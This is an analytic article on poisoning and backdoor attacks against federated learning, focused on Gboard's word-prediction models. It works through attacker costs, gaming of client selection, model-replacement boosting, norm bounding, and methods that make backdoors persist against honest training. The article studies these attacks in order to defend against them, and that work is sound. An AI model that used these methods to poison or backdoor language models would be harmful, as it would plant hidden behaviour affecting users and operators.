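*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Google's system, now in production for Gboard, in which phones no longer compute updates. Each phone uploads encrypted training data, and Google's servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running.

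For a Japanese model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, much longer than the one to ten days Avent and colleagues had given as typical. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Most of the rest never received a task from the server. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, then used all of them, as evenly as possible, over 3,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each. Filling those rounds took 19.5 million uploads, so it used each one once or twice.

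Sampling in the new system still decides which round an upload goes into, but it no longer leaves any upload out, so even one compromised phone is certain to appear in the run if it uploads in time. An attacker with 0.01% of the uploads would have 1,780 phones, which would appear about 1,950 times.

On the other hand, the attacker can no longer send an arbitrary update, because the server computes the updates itself. An attacker who controls the phone's software could upload any data they like, but nothing else. Model poisoning as researchers normally describe it should therefore be impossible in this system unless the attacker also breaks the server's protections. For the operator, that benefit seems to outweigh the loss of some clean rounds.

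### What an appearance costs

Nobody seems to have published a price for appearing in a federated model's training, but one follows from the unit prices already given and the mean nm/N. To appear once per round on average, an attacker needs nm/N = 1, and so m = N/n devices. If each device costs c, the total is

$$\text{cost of one appearance per round} = \frac{cN}{n}$$

With ten million clients (N) and a cohort of 1,000 (n), this means 10,000 devices. They cost $250,000 at $25 each, or $10,000 to rent at $1 each if every rented device runs the target app. If only 1% do, the rental cost is $1 million. With a cohort of 100, the number of devices and all of these costs are ten times as high. For Gboard's Portuguese model in Portugal, N/n is only 128, and 128 phones at $25 each cost $3,200.

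If an average of one compromised client were selected per round, about 37% of rounds would have none and 26% would have two or more. An attacker who wanted at least one in 95% of rounds would need three times as many compromised devices.

Dividing by the number of rounds gives the cost of a single appearance, cN/(nT). Over 2,000 rounds with a cohort of 1,000, each appearance costs $125 with bought phones and $5 with rented ones. An attacker who needs only one appearance in the whole run has a 95% chance of getting it with 15 bought phones, which cost $375. The phones would then cost very little compared with the fixed cost of the engineers.

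If all clients have equal weight, a larger cohort makes each appearance cheaper but doesn't change the cost of a given average share of the total weight. Each selected client has a 1/n share of the average, so an attacker's average share is q whatever the cohort size. In a federation of ten million, a 0.1% share costs $250,000 in phones whether the cohort is 100 or 10,000. The operator's choice of n determines whether the attacker gets that share as a few large contributions or as many small ones. If the server doesn't limit the size of updates, an attacker who can do lasting harm with one update would prefer frequent appearances, even at a low weight. If the server does limit it, the attacker's preference is less clear.

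### Random sampling and fixed frequency in experiments

Researchers who simulate attacks have to decide when the malicious clients take part. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In a random-sampling attack, a fixed fraction of the clients is malicious, the server draws its cohorts at random, and the number of malicious clients in each round comes out hypergeometric. In a fixed-frequency attack, exactly one malicious client takes part every f rounds. To make the two comparable, they set

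$$f = \frac{1}{qn}$$

which gives both attacks the same average number of appearances. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, 3.3% malicious clients corresponded to one appearance in every round and 0.33% to one in every ten.

The two attacks behaved similarly, but the fixed-frequency attack was slightly more effective. Sun and colleagues used it for the rest of their analysis, partly to give the attacker an extra advantage and partly to make the results easier to read. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, used fixed frequency for some of their experiments because the results vary less between trials. According to *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), backdoor research still assumes either a fixed pool of malicious clients or a fixed frequency.

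Yoo and Kwak state the assumptions behind the fixed schedule: a round has at most one malicious client, and malicious clients are so rare in the population that the draws are nearly independent. The wait until a malicious client is next selected then follows a geometric distribution with mean f, and the fixed schedule replaces that random wait with its average.

Experimenters can also simulate malicious fractions too small for their number of clients by setting how often a malicious client appears. Yoo and Kwak had 100 clients and wanted to test a malicious fraction of 0.1%, which is a tenth of a client. With ten clients per round, they could represent it as one appearance every 100 rounds. That frequency is right for a cohort of ten, but the malicious client then has about a tenth of the weight in its round. In a real cohort of 1,000 at the same 0.1%, a malicious client would appear about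 once per round with a thousandth of the weight. The average share is the same, but a model may well respond differently to a rare malicious update with a large weight than to frequent ones with small weights.

Some experiments also have malicious clients take part far too often. Yoo and Kwak point out that an earlier attack, which splits a backdoor among several clients, looked effective when malicious clients took part every round or every second round. If 1% of clients are malicious and each round selects ten clients, a malicious client should take part once every ten rounds on average. The backdoor did not last when Yoo and Kwak tested the attack at that frequency.

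Even with the right average, a fixed schedule omits most of the variation that random sampling produces. With a cohort of 1,000 and 2,000 rounds, it gives the attacker's ten phones exactly two appearances in total, 1,000 rounds apart. Under random sampling, they have a 13.5% chance of no appearances, 27% of one, 27% of two and 32% of three or more. The gaps between appearances also vary. When the average gap is 100 rounds, about one in ten is ten rounds or shorter, and one in twenty is longer than 300. A schedule that selects one malicious client at a time also cannot produce a cohort with several, including the malicious majority that some robust aggregation rules cannot withstand.

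Chance also matters for Cao and Gong's objection about compromised clients appearing near the end of training. Under fixed frequency, the experimenter controls whether one appears late by choosing when the schedule starts, whereas random sampling gives a late appearance a definite probability. With 0.01% of clients compromised, the chance that at least one is selected in the last ten rounds is 9.5% at a cohort of 100, 63% at 1,000 and 99.85% at 6,500. For the cohorts that Google uses, Cao and Gong conceded too much when they called a late appearance improbable.

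## When the attacker can influence selection

The figures so far are based on the assumption that the server is as likely to pick a compromised client as an honest one. This cannot be exactly right for phones. Xu and colleagues point out that a cross-device server has limited control over its sample, because it can pick only from phones that currently meet certain conditions. An attacker's phones will be in more cohorts if they meet those conditions more often than other people's phones do.

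### Which phones are eligible

The rule that a phone must be idle, charging and on an unmetered network protects its user's battery and data allowance. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* describes Google's original system, in which a phone also stops training as soon as it no longer meets these conditions. According to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), an early account of training Gboard, most phones meet these conditions overnight. Google saw the number of phones taking part vary fourfold over the day in a mostly American population.

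*FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) measured something similar for a LinkedIn app. About 70% of devices were on wi-fi, 34% had a battery at least 80% full, and 93% had a recent enough operating system, but only 22% met all three conditions.

An attacker who buys a phone can leave it idle, plugged in and connected to wi-fi all day. This breaks no rule and requires no change to the software, so even a data poisoner can do it. If the attacker instead infects a phone that its owner still uses, the owner's habits determine when it meets these conditions. But the eligibility check runs on the phone, so a model poisoner could probably make the check pass at any time.

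Attackers can also get more updates accepted by responding quickly. The server typically invites 130% of the phones it needs, because some drop out, and rejects updates that arrive late. In Google's session logs, 75% of sessions ended with an accepted update and 22% finished too late. A model poisoner doesn't need to train anything and could send a prepared update at once. If its updates always arrived in time, the server would accept them about a third more often than an average phone's.

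Attackers may also be able to choose which model their phones help train. Google intended the 2018 Gboard model for users of American and Canadian English, but many of the phones that trained it were in India and other countries where Android often defaults to American English. Until Google fixed this, a language setting was apparently enough to put a phone in the wrong population.

### How much the attacker's share grows

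Maric and Abbas give a formula for unequal participation. If each malicious client takes part with probability $p_B$ and each honest one with probability $p_H$, the expected malicious share among participants is

$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{m\,p_B}{m\,p_B + (N-m)\,p_H}$$

When the two probabilities are equal, they cancel and the share is m/N. When m is much smaller than N, the share is roughly q times $p_B/p_H$.

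Suppose the attacker controls 1,000 phones in a federation of ten million. If those phones are always available and honest ones are available 5% of the time, an average of 499,950 honest phones are available alongside the attacker's 1,000. The attacker's share of available phones rises from 0.01% to about 0.2%, the same share they would have with 20,000 phones that were available as often as honest ones.

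If the server then samples at random from the available phones, the results are:

| Honest phones available | Attacker's share | Rounds with a compromised client, cohort of 100 | Same, cohort of 1,000 | Phones needed for one appearance per round, cohort of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the attacker's | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10,000 ($250,000) |
| 22% of the time | 0.045% | 4.4% | 37% | 2,200 ($55,000) |
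| 5% of the time | 0.2% | 18% | 86% | 500 ($12,500) |

The middle row uses LinkedIn's figure, which is probably more accurate for phones that charge overnight, since 5% is only 72 minutes a day. Even with that figure, the attacker's costs fall by more than three-quarters.

The daily average also obscures variation within the day. If 40% of honest phones were available at night and 10% by day, an always-available phone would be overrepresented by a factor of 2.5 at night and 10 by day.

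These are upper limits, because $p_B = 1$ is hard to reach with unaltered software. Google's server sets when each phone should check in again, and is designed to keep phones from connecting more often than the scheduled training requires. A phone on a shelf would follow that schedule unless the attacker had changed its code. Maric and Abbas's simulations give all clients the same participation probability, so they don't test the formula.

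### An experiment on availability

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, noticed that Gboard's charging rule lets attackers be available when honest users are not, and they tested how much this helps an attack. They simulated 200 rounds with five of 50 clients in each, using two datasets of small images. From round 75 on, the malicious clients trained on false labels for one class, for example marking dogs as cats. The probability α that each place in the cohort went to a malicious client ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

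When at least 10% of clients were malicious, recall on the attacked class (the share of its images that the model labels correctly) fell by more than 20% in some settings, and it fell most at α = 0.9. In a separate test with 10% malicious clients and no boost to their availability, recall fell by about 2% to 10%. When fewer than 10% of clients were malicious, availability made little difference because there were too few of them to fill the extra places.

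Maric and Abbas's formula shows how extreme these settings are. When 10% of clients are malicious, α = 0.6 means that malicious clients are 13.5 times as available as honest ones, and α = 0.9 means 81 times. The ratio in the example with 5% honest availability was 20. If only 0.01% of clients were malicious, reaching α = 0.6 would take a ratio of about 15,000. The experiment is good evidence that availability strengthens an attacker who already holds a large share of a small federation, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who holds 0.01% of a large one.

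### Blocking honest updates

An attacker can also change who takes part by removing honest clients. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between the clients and the server, for instance in a compromised router, and blocks traffic from selected clients. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker joins the training as an ordinary client in order to see the shared model after each round.
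2. They measure how much each round improved the model on one target class, using their own sample of that class.
3. They credit the improvement to every client that took part in the round. After some dozens of rounds, the clients with the highest average credit are probably the ones that hold the target class.
4. They block those clients' updates for the rest of the training.

One test used a text classifier with 60 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Fifteen of the 60 held data from the target class. When traffic was unencrypted, so that the attacker could inspect each client's update, blocking five clients cut accuracy on that class from 87% to 17%. Severi and colleagues do not expect unencrypted traffic in practice, but accuracy still fell to 22% with encryption. The attack depended on choosing the right clients. In a similar test on another class, blocking five at random left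 accuracy almost unchanged, at 54% compared with 53% without blocking. Under encryption, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

This attack would be much harder against a phone keyboard. The five blocked clients were a third of the clients that held the class. If a million phones held the relevant data, the attacker would have to block over 300,000 to reach the same share. The attacker would also need to see the same phones repeatedly. Severi and colleagues estimate that, with N clients and n sampled per round, the number of rounds before every client has appeared at least once grows roughly as (N/n) log N. For ten million phones and a cohort of 1,000, that is about 160,000 rounds, while Gboard's training runs last a few thousand at most.

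However, some attackers would not need to identify individual phones. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government might want to censor a word-prediction model for a minority language. If the language's speakers live mostly in one region, the government could block all updates from that region. It would pay nothing per device and would not depend on which phones are sampled, so neither the cost of compromising phones nor client sampling would protect against it.

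Blocking is a poor way to strengthen ordinary poisoning, though, because an attacker would have to block about half of all honest updates to double the compromised clients' share of a cohort.

An attacker inside the data centre could do similar harm. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the computer hosting a trusted execution environment and can therefore decide which updates reach it. In its example, the attacker admits 50 of 75 clients and leaves out the 25 with pictures of trucks, and the resulting model recognises trucks poorly. Gboard's newer system also relies on trusted execution environments, but this attacker would have to break into the operator's servers rather than compromise phones.

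### Waiting for a small cohort

A compromised client does not have to attack every time the server selects it. Maric and Abbas warn that attackers could wait for "thin rounds", in which few clients take part and each update has more weight. They credit *SNOOP*, by Zhang, Liu and Wang, with demonstrating this. That paper is hard to trace, and Maric and Abbas give no figures from it, so their one-sentence description is currently the only support for the claim.

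On phones, an attacker probably gains little from thin rounds. The 2018 Gboard system aimed for 100 clients per round and required at least 80, so a thin round could raise a client's weight from 1/100 to at most 1/80, a gain of 25%. The later Gboard runs required at least 6,500 clients in every round. When honest phones are scarce, a server with such a minimum takes longer to fill the cohort but does not shrink it. The scarcity still helps the attacker by lowering $p_H$, but not by reducing $n$. Thin rounds seem a bigger problem for satellites, which Maric and Abbas mainly have in mind, or for small federations without a minimum.

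Attackers can also adjust their effort to the stage of training. *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that varying the number of malicious clients during training did more damage than keeping it fixed. An attacker whose phones are always available has the most freedom to vary that number.

### When the server selects by performance

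The server in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* picks at random among the phones that have checked in, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating its usefulness. Many researchers would like servers to favour the clients that speed up training most, which would give attackers a reason to exaggerate how much their clients help.

In one such scheme, from *Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2020), the server draws d candidates and requests each one's loss, a measure of how badly the current model fits that client's data. It then keeps the n candidates with the highest loss. A compromised client that always reports an enormous loss is selected whenever it is a candidate. If the server draws candidates uniformly from N clients, the compromised client's chance of selection rises from n/N to d/N. With ten candidates for each place, this multiplies the attacker's share by ten, in addition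 to any gain from availability. The 1,000 phones that made up 0.2% of available clients would then fill about 2% of each cohort.

More recent schemes have the same weakness. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) relies on a score that clients calculate from their own data, and concedes that malicious clients could lie about the score to get selected often. It proposes, as future work, that the server calculate the score in a way that preserves privacy.

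A score that the server calculates is harder to fake, but attackers can still influence it. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) tested scores meant for rewarding clients and found that a client could raise its own score or lower another's. Raising its own score sometimes improved the model, so a check on accuracy would not have caught it. *VARS-FL* (2026) selects clients by a reputation based on how much their past updates helped, and assumes that all clients are honest. An attacker could behave well until its reputation was high before attacking. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this tactic and responds by favouring only clients with a good record both overall and in their last ten selections. This slows convergence, because the server has little information about clients in the early rounds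 and has to choose almost at random.

### What the countermeasures cost

Limiting how often each phone can take part reduces the advantage of constant availability. Gboard does this for privacy, using a timer on the phone that blocks it from training again for one to six days. In the Mexican run, a phone could take part at most five times, less than four times the average, however long it stayed plugged in. But the phone itself enforces the limit, and Xu and colleagues promise privacy only for "well-behaved clients". A data poisoner would still be subject to the limit, but a model poisoner who had already defeated attestation could presumably reset the timer.

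Small federations have too few clients for strict limits on how often each one takes part. The run for Portuguese in Portugal had to fill about 3.4 million places from 830,000 phones, so a limit of four per phone would have forced the operator to train for fewer rounds or use smaller cohorts. Maric and Abbas suggest reducing the weight of clients that take part suspiciously often, but the server would have to recognise returning clients, which conflicts with letting phones take part anonymously.

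Requiring a minimum cohort size protects against rounds with few clients but slows training. Maric and Abbas simulated 200 clients that each took part 3% of the time, or six per round on average, and discarded every round with fewer than eight. This removed the spikes in error that attackers had caused, but about three-quarters of rounds fall below that minimum, and training needed nearly 300 time slots to settle. Saving updates until there were eight restored most of the speed. But saved updates may be out of date by the time the server uses them, and a minimum doesn't reduce an attacker's higher average share.

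Random selection by the server prevents clients from getting into a cohort through what they report, but it gives up the faster training that performance-based selection is meant to provide. As a compromise, *Oort* (2020) caps each client's score, chooses at random among the high scorers, and drops a client after a set number of selections.

Random selection alone can't correct for differences in availability, because the server still draws from whichever phones are available. It could select phones from the whole population and wait for them to become eligible, but each round might then take a day. An early Gboard model took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, and at one round a day it would have taken over eight years. The newer Gboard system that Daly and colleagues describe avoids this delay by collecting uploads for about six days before training. A phone that charges for an hour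 each night then has nearly as good a chance of contributing as one left charging on a shelf, as long as the server accepts the same number of uploads from each.

To counter blocked updates, Severi and colleagues have the server find the clients that help most with the target class and double their chance of selection. In the unencrypted text test, this raised accuracy from 17% to 96%, above the 87% without any attack. But this is a form of performance-based selection, so an attacker could try to get the extra selections by sending helpful updates first.

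Operators can also make honest phones available more often by relaxing the eligibility rules. Wang and colleagues note that phones don't need to be charging to train small models. If the eligibility conditions are independent, dropping the battery condition would raise the share of LinkedIn's devices that qualify from 22% to about 65%. The most an attacker could gain from constant availability would then fall from 4.5 times to 1.5 times. This change would drain users' batteries more, but it would also make training fairer, since strict rules leave out people with older phones or without regular access to wi-fi. Adding rules against attackers, such as a minimum account age, would leave out more honest users.

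## What one appearance can do and how long the effect lasts

Even an attacker whose phones are always available misses some rounds. The recovery premise is that honest updates repair the model during those rounds. Whether they succeed depends on how much the attacker can change the model in one appearance, which depends mostly on whether the server limits the size of updates.

### One update under plain averaging

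Suppose the shared model is $w_t$ and the attacker would like the server to end up with a different model, $w^*$. If the attacker trained $w^*$ and sent the difference $w^* - w_t$, as an honest client would, averaging would shrink it to almost nothing. In model replacement, the attacker first multiplies the difference by a boost factor β that cancels the averaging. Sun and colleagues give the formula, which for a compromised client numbered 1 is

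$$\Delta_1 = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_t} d_j}{\eta\, d_1}$$

Substituting this into the FedAvg formula gives

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t,\, k \neq 1} \frac{d_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} d_j}\,\Delta_k$$

The old model no longer appears in the result, which is $w^*$ plus the honest clients' contribution. That contribution is small once the model is nearly trained.

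If all clients have equal weight and η = 1, the boost factor is the cohort size n. To move a parameter from 2.0 to 2.5, the attacker sends an update of 50 in a cohort of 100, or 3,250 in a cohort of 6,500, so a larger cohort doesn't prevent the attack. Weighting clients by their number of examples helps the attacker slightly, because a client can claim to have more data than it does. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, gives every client the same weight.

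*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) introduced model replacement and tested it with a single malicious client that the server selected once. In one test, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR10 images, and the attacker wanted it to label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. In another, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a next-word predictor, and the attacker wanted it to finish a certain sentence with a certain word. In both tests, backdoor accuracy (how often the model gave the attacker's answer) jumped to almost 100% in the round when the client was selected, then declined gradually. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. When the attacker only corrupted the client's data and did not boost its update, one appearance did not insert a backdoor.

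The attacker doesn't need to know n and η exactly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a boost factor below the full value still gave high backdoor accuracy, and that one well above it did not break the model. They also inserted ten backdoors at once, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Model replacement also works for untargeted attacks, with a useless model as $w^*$. If $w^*$ consists of random parameters, honest clients can repair the model only by retraining it from scratch. If the attacker sends numbers too large for the software to handle, honest clients probably can't repair it at all. So under plain averaging, the recovery premise fails against an untargeted model poisoner and is doubtful against a backdoor.

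### One update under norm bounding

Now suppose the server uses norm bounding with a limit S and gives all clients equal weight. The attacker can still boost the update, but the server shrinks it back to length S. The attacker's contribution to the new model is η/n times that shortened update, so

$$\Big\lVert \frac{\eta}{n}\,\Delta_1 \Big\rVert \le \frac{\eta S}{n}$$

One appearance therefore moves the model by at most ηS/n. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, with 30 clients per round, η = 1 and S = 3, that maximum was 0.1. The model can end up twice that distance from where an honest client in the same place would have moved it, because the honest update might have pointed the opposite way.

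Unlike the boost factor, this bound makes cohort size matter. In a cohort of 6,500, one appearance moves the model by at most 1/6,500 of a full-length update. To move it further, the attacker has to accumulate influence over many appearances. A run of T rounds contains Tnq of them on average, so the most they can add up to is

$$Tnq \cdot \frac{\eta S}{n} = Tq\,\eta S$$

The cohort size cancels out. With η = 1 and 2,000 rounds, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients can push the model by 0.2S over the whole run, and one who controls 0.1% can push it by 2S. If every client sent a full-length update in the same direction, a single round would move the model by S.

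These totals are small, but the attacker could still do harm. Honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel, so an ordinary round moves the model by much less than S. A small push in a well-chosen direction can also have a large effect. And the totals count only the direct push, leaving out any effect of honest clients training from a model that the attacker has already shifted.

The evidence fits the idea that norm bounding stops sudden attacks much better than slow ones. Dao and colleagues had all their malicious clients, 10% of the total, attack in a single round. On CIFAR10, the backdoor succeeded 99.4% of the time under plain averaging and 0.0% under norm bounding. When the same share of clients instead attacked whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, norm bounding only reduced the success rate from 58.2% to 48.9%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who combined clipping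 with noise, found that a single-round attack needed at least 5% of the clients in the round, or 50 out of 1,000, to work. Random sampling would practically never put 50 compromised clients in one round if the compromised fraction of all clients were in the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

A patient attacker may need far fewer. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Neves (2025) gave an attacker one of 1,000 clients in a federation that used ten clients per round. The client kept its updates close in size to honest ones. The server selected it about 15 times over 1,000 rounds, and each time backdoor accuracy rose a little and then slipped back slightly. By the end, accuracy on three backdoors had reached between 79% and 97%. Each appearance carried a tenth of the round's weight, so the 15 add up to about 1.5 full updates, which is less than the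 2S available to an attacker with 0.1% of clients over 2,000 rounds. With only ten clients per round, Neves's attacker made a few large changes to the model. In a cohort of 6,500, it would make thousands of small ones, and it is unclear whether those would work as well.

The bound also assumes that the server can enforce the limit. To protect privacy, many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it can't clip them individually. If the phones do the clipping instead, a model poisoner can skip it and go back to model replacement. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cryptographic proofs could show that an update is within the limit, but that making them efficient was still a research problem. Google's newer Gboard system avoids this difficulty because its servers compute the updates.

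### Why honest training erases a backdoor, and when it doesn't

Honest clients remove a backdoor unintentionally, by training the model on their own data, which changes some of the parameters the attacker relied on. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with the example of a backdoor stored in a single parameter. If honest clients also use that parameter, their updates may push it back in any later round, so the chance that the backdoor survives keeps falling.

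A simplified model shows how this forgetting competes with accumulation. Let δ be the distance the attacker has pushed the model towards the backdoor. Suppose the average honest update points back by a fraction λ of that distance. On average, the attacker adds ηqS in each round and honest clients remove ηλδ. The two balance when

$$\delta = \frac{qS}{\lambda}$$

If the attacker leaves, the distance after r more rounds is $\delta_0(1-\eta\lambda)^r$, where $\delta_0$ is the distance when they leave. With η = 1 and λ = 5%, the distance halves after about 14 rounds. With λ = 0.1%, that takes about 690 rounds, and the attacker can also push the model 50 times as far. When λ is zero, the distance never shrinks. Real training is more complicated, but the recovery premise largely depends on the size of λ.

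A higher server learning rate η makes the attack succeed faster, but it also makes the backdoor fade faster once the attack stops, as Dao and colleagues observed. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. In the 2018 image test, the server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the clients' average in each round, so the backdoor would probably have faded sooner at η = 1.

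λ should be large if many honest clients hold data that contradicts the backdoor. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the images under attack, and could use them to correct the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had given such images only to the attacker, although they note that the attack also works without this advantage and then fades faster. They saw the same pattern in text. Backdoors triggered by a common phrase faded sooner than ones triggered by a rare phrase, because honest users write the common phrase too. In their word predictor, 94% of the parameters were embeddings, which are the numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If hardly anyone types a word, hardly anyone corrects what the attacker did to it.

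Neves tested this more systematically. In the runs below, 1% of clients were malicious and attacked whenever the server selected them during 300 rounds, after which everyone behaved honestly:

| Backdoor | Honest clients with contrary data | Peak accuracy | 100 rounds later | 300 rounds later | 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled as trucks | Many | 92.8% | 90.7% | 80.5% | 33.3% |
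| Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks | Few or none | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 90.8% |
| Dogs labelled as cats, with no dogs in honest data | None | 96.3% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Insulting word after a Reddit phrase about Athens | Few | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three image backdoors behaved as expected. Even the one that honest clients could contradict took hundreds of rounds to fade, which is too slow for an operator who expects quick recovery. But the Reddit backdoor vanished within 100 rounds, even though its trigger was unusual. The Reddit test is the closest to a phone keyboard, so the image results may overstate how long a backdoor would last in Gboard.

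### Attacks designed to last

Attackers can also make λ smaller by choosing which parameters to change. Zhang and colleagues' attack exploits the way honest training concentrates its changes in a small number of parameters in any one round. The attacker looks at how the shared model changed in the previous round, avoids the parameters that changed most (the top 1%, for example), and stores the backdoor in the others. In a Reddit test with norm bounding, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy after 11 rounds, while a backdoor stored this way did so after 67. Across their tests, this method usually made backdoors last two to five times as long.

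Sampling makes this attack harder because the attacker needs two consecutive versions of the model to see how it changed in the previous round, and a randomly selected phone rarely gets them. When Wen, Geiping and colleagues tested the method with random selection in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), they had to estimate the busy parameters from the attacker's own data. Noise also hinders the attacker because it disturbs the quiet parameters as much as the busy ones. When Zhang and colleagues' server added a little noise to each update, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13 and the modified one's from 70 to 41. Gboard adds noise for privacy, so such backdoors may fade faster there than in an undefended system.

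In Wen and colleagues' own attack, the attacker uses their own data to simulate several future rounds of honest training before sending an update, then adjusts the update so that the backdoor still works at the end of the simulation. The attacker controlled one client in each of 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500 of a 2,000-round run, and the server used norm bounding. Averaged over five runs and all the rounds after the last attack, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR10 was 74%, against 48% for the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. On Reddit, the averages were 31% and 11%. One CIFAR10 run showed an unusually wide gap, with accuracy of about 65% against 25% after the attack period.

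In these experiments, the attacker supplied 100 of the 5,000 updates sent during the attack period, or 2%. This is 20 times the ceiling Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning and 200 times their ceiling for model poisoning. The results show that a backdoor can survive 1,500 honest rounds despite norm bounding, but they don't show that an attacker with a realistic share of clients could have inserted it.

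The attacks from 2018 to 2022 are now mostly of historical interest, and the reported effects of newer ones last much longer. *SPA* (2025) makes the model represent inputs that contain the trigger much like ordinary members of the target class, so honest training is less likely to separate the two. With three malicious clients attacking during 100 rounds and no defence, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. *DOPA* (2025) reports a success rate close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds with a single malicious client under several defences, though under the trimmed mean the attack remained effective for only 1,200 rounds.

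Some of this apparent persistence may have little to do with poisoning. Several recent attacks optimise the trigger, usually a pattern of pixels, until the model responds to it strongly. In Dao and colleagues' CIFAR10 tests, two such backdoors lasted for nearly all of the 300 honest rounds after the attack, with or without norm bounding. On images of handwritten characters, one of the two lasted only 40 rounds under plain averaging and 78 under norm bounding. On CIFAR10, though, one of the triggers already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so less of its success came from poisoning that honest training could undo. These attacks also require altering the input when someone uses the model, which would be hard with a sentence that a stranger types on their own phone.

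Dao and colleagues also found that the method from *Neurotoxin* worked less well when the malicious clients had different training data, because each then chose different parameters to change. Compromised phones with real users would normally have different data. An attacker who controls the phones' software could give them all the same data, but one who can only poison the data might struggle to do so.

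Both older and newer results show that a backdoor can fade quickly at first and then linger. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) attacked a system that detects crimes in surveillance video, so that it would treat crimes in dim light as normal. With intermittent attacks, backdoor accuracy peaked at 57% and usually settled below 40% within about 20 rounds. But it was above 25% in an average of 336 of the rounds after the attack. An unattacked model would also miss some crimes in dim light, so part of that 25% may be ordinary error. The experiment had only four clients, and all of them took part in every round, so its results are more relevant to training across institutions than across phones.

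### When the server selects an attacker near the end

All of these lifespans assume that honest training continues after the attack. Cao and Gong object that in the worst case it might not. If the server selects a compromised client at the very end of training, the operator ships a poisoned model even if every earlier attack has faded.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results strengthen this objection. They inserted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round run. Backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, because honest clients were all training the model on the same common patterns, so their updates were large and pointed the same way. Backdoors from after round 1,000 tended to last a long time, because by then honest updates mostly reflected quirks of each client's data and cancelled out. A late appearance therefore leaves honest clients fewer rounds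 to remove the backdoor, and each round removes less of it.

The end of training is also not always clear, because operators may keep training a model after its release and send out new versions from time to time. For people who use a version, training ended when the operator made it. If that version contains a backdoor, the backdoor will work until the next release, even though honest clients may remove it from the model still being trained before then.

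The objection holds under plain averaging. One late appearance is enough to replace the model, and an attacker with 0.01% of clients is likely to get one with the cohorts Google uses. The objection is much weaker under norm bounding, because the same attacker can push the model by only about 0.001ηS in total over the last ten rounds, whatever the cohort size, so a single late selection hardly matters. The attacker would have to keep pushing over hundreds of late rounds, which is closer to what Neves tested than to the sudden accident that Cao and Gong describe.

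### Testing the model and going back to an earlier one

An operator could reply that the server can recover without relying on honest clients. It can save a copy of the model after each round, test the new version, and return to the previous copy if the test finds a problem.

Rolling back the model works well when the damage is large and general. If a ten-class image classifier falls from 86% accuracy to 10% in one round, any reasonable test set will show it, and the operator loses one round of work. The total delay depends on how often this happens. With 0.01% of clients compromised and a cohort of 1,000, the server would have to discard 9.5% of rounds. With a cohort of 6,500, it would discard about half of them, and training would take about twice as long. If the attacker had 0.1% of clients and the cohort stayed at 6,500, only about one round in 670 would be clean. Rollback would then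 be impractical, and norm bounding would be a much better defense.

Smaller losses in accuracy are harder to detect. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, accuracy normally fluctuated by two or three percentage points between rounds. Intermittent attacks lowered it by less than that, 1.7 points on average, while continuous attacks lowered it by 7.5. The operator could average over many rounds to reduce the noise, but would still have no unattacked model to compare with.

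The reply mostly fails against a backdoor, because the model passes the test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the usual measures show how well a model has learned its main task, not what else it has learned. To find the backdoor, the operator would have to try the trigger. The word predictor in their experiments had a dictionary of 50,000 words, so trying every single word would be easy, but there are 125 trillion three-word phrases. An operator could still test the phrases an attacker would be most likely to choose, such as the names of ethnic groups, politicians and large companies. That would probably catch a backdoor that produces hate speech, but not one that recommends a particular restaurant.

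An operator who learns of a backdoor, perhaps from users' complaints, has to decide which saved copy of the model to trust. If a single boosted update inserted the backdoor, the operator can run the trigger on the old copies and find the round in which it began to work. If the attacker built up the backdoor over hundreds of rounds, there may be no clear starting point, and a copy old enough to be clean may lack much of the training. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes a way for the server to restore a model without making honest clients start from scratch, but the server has to detect the attack first.

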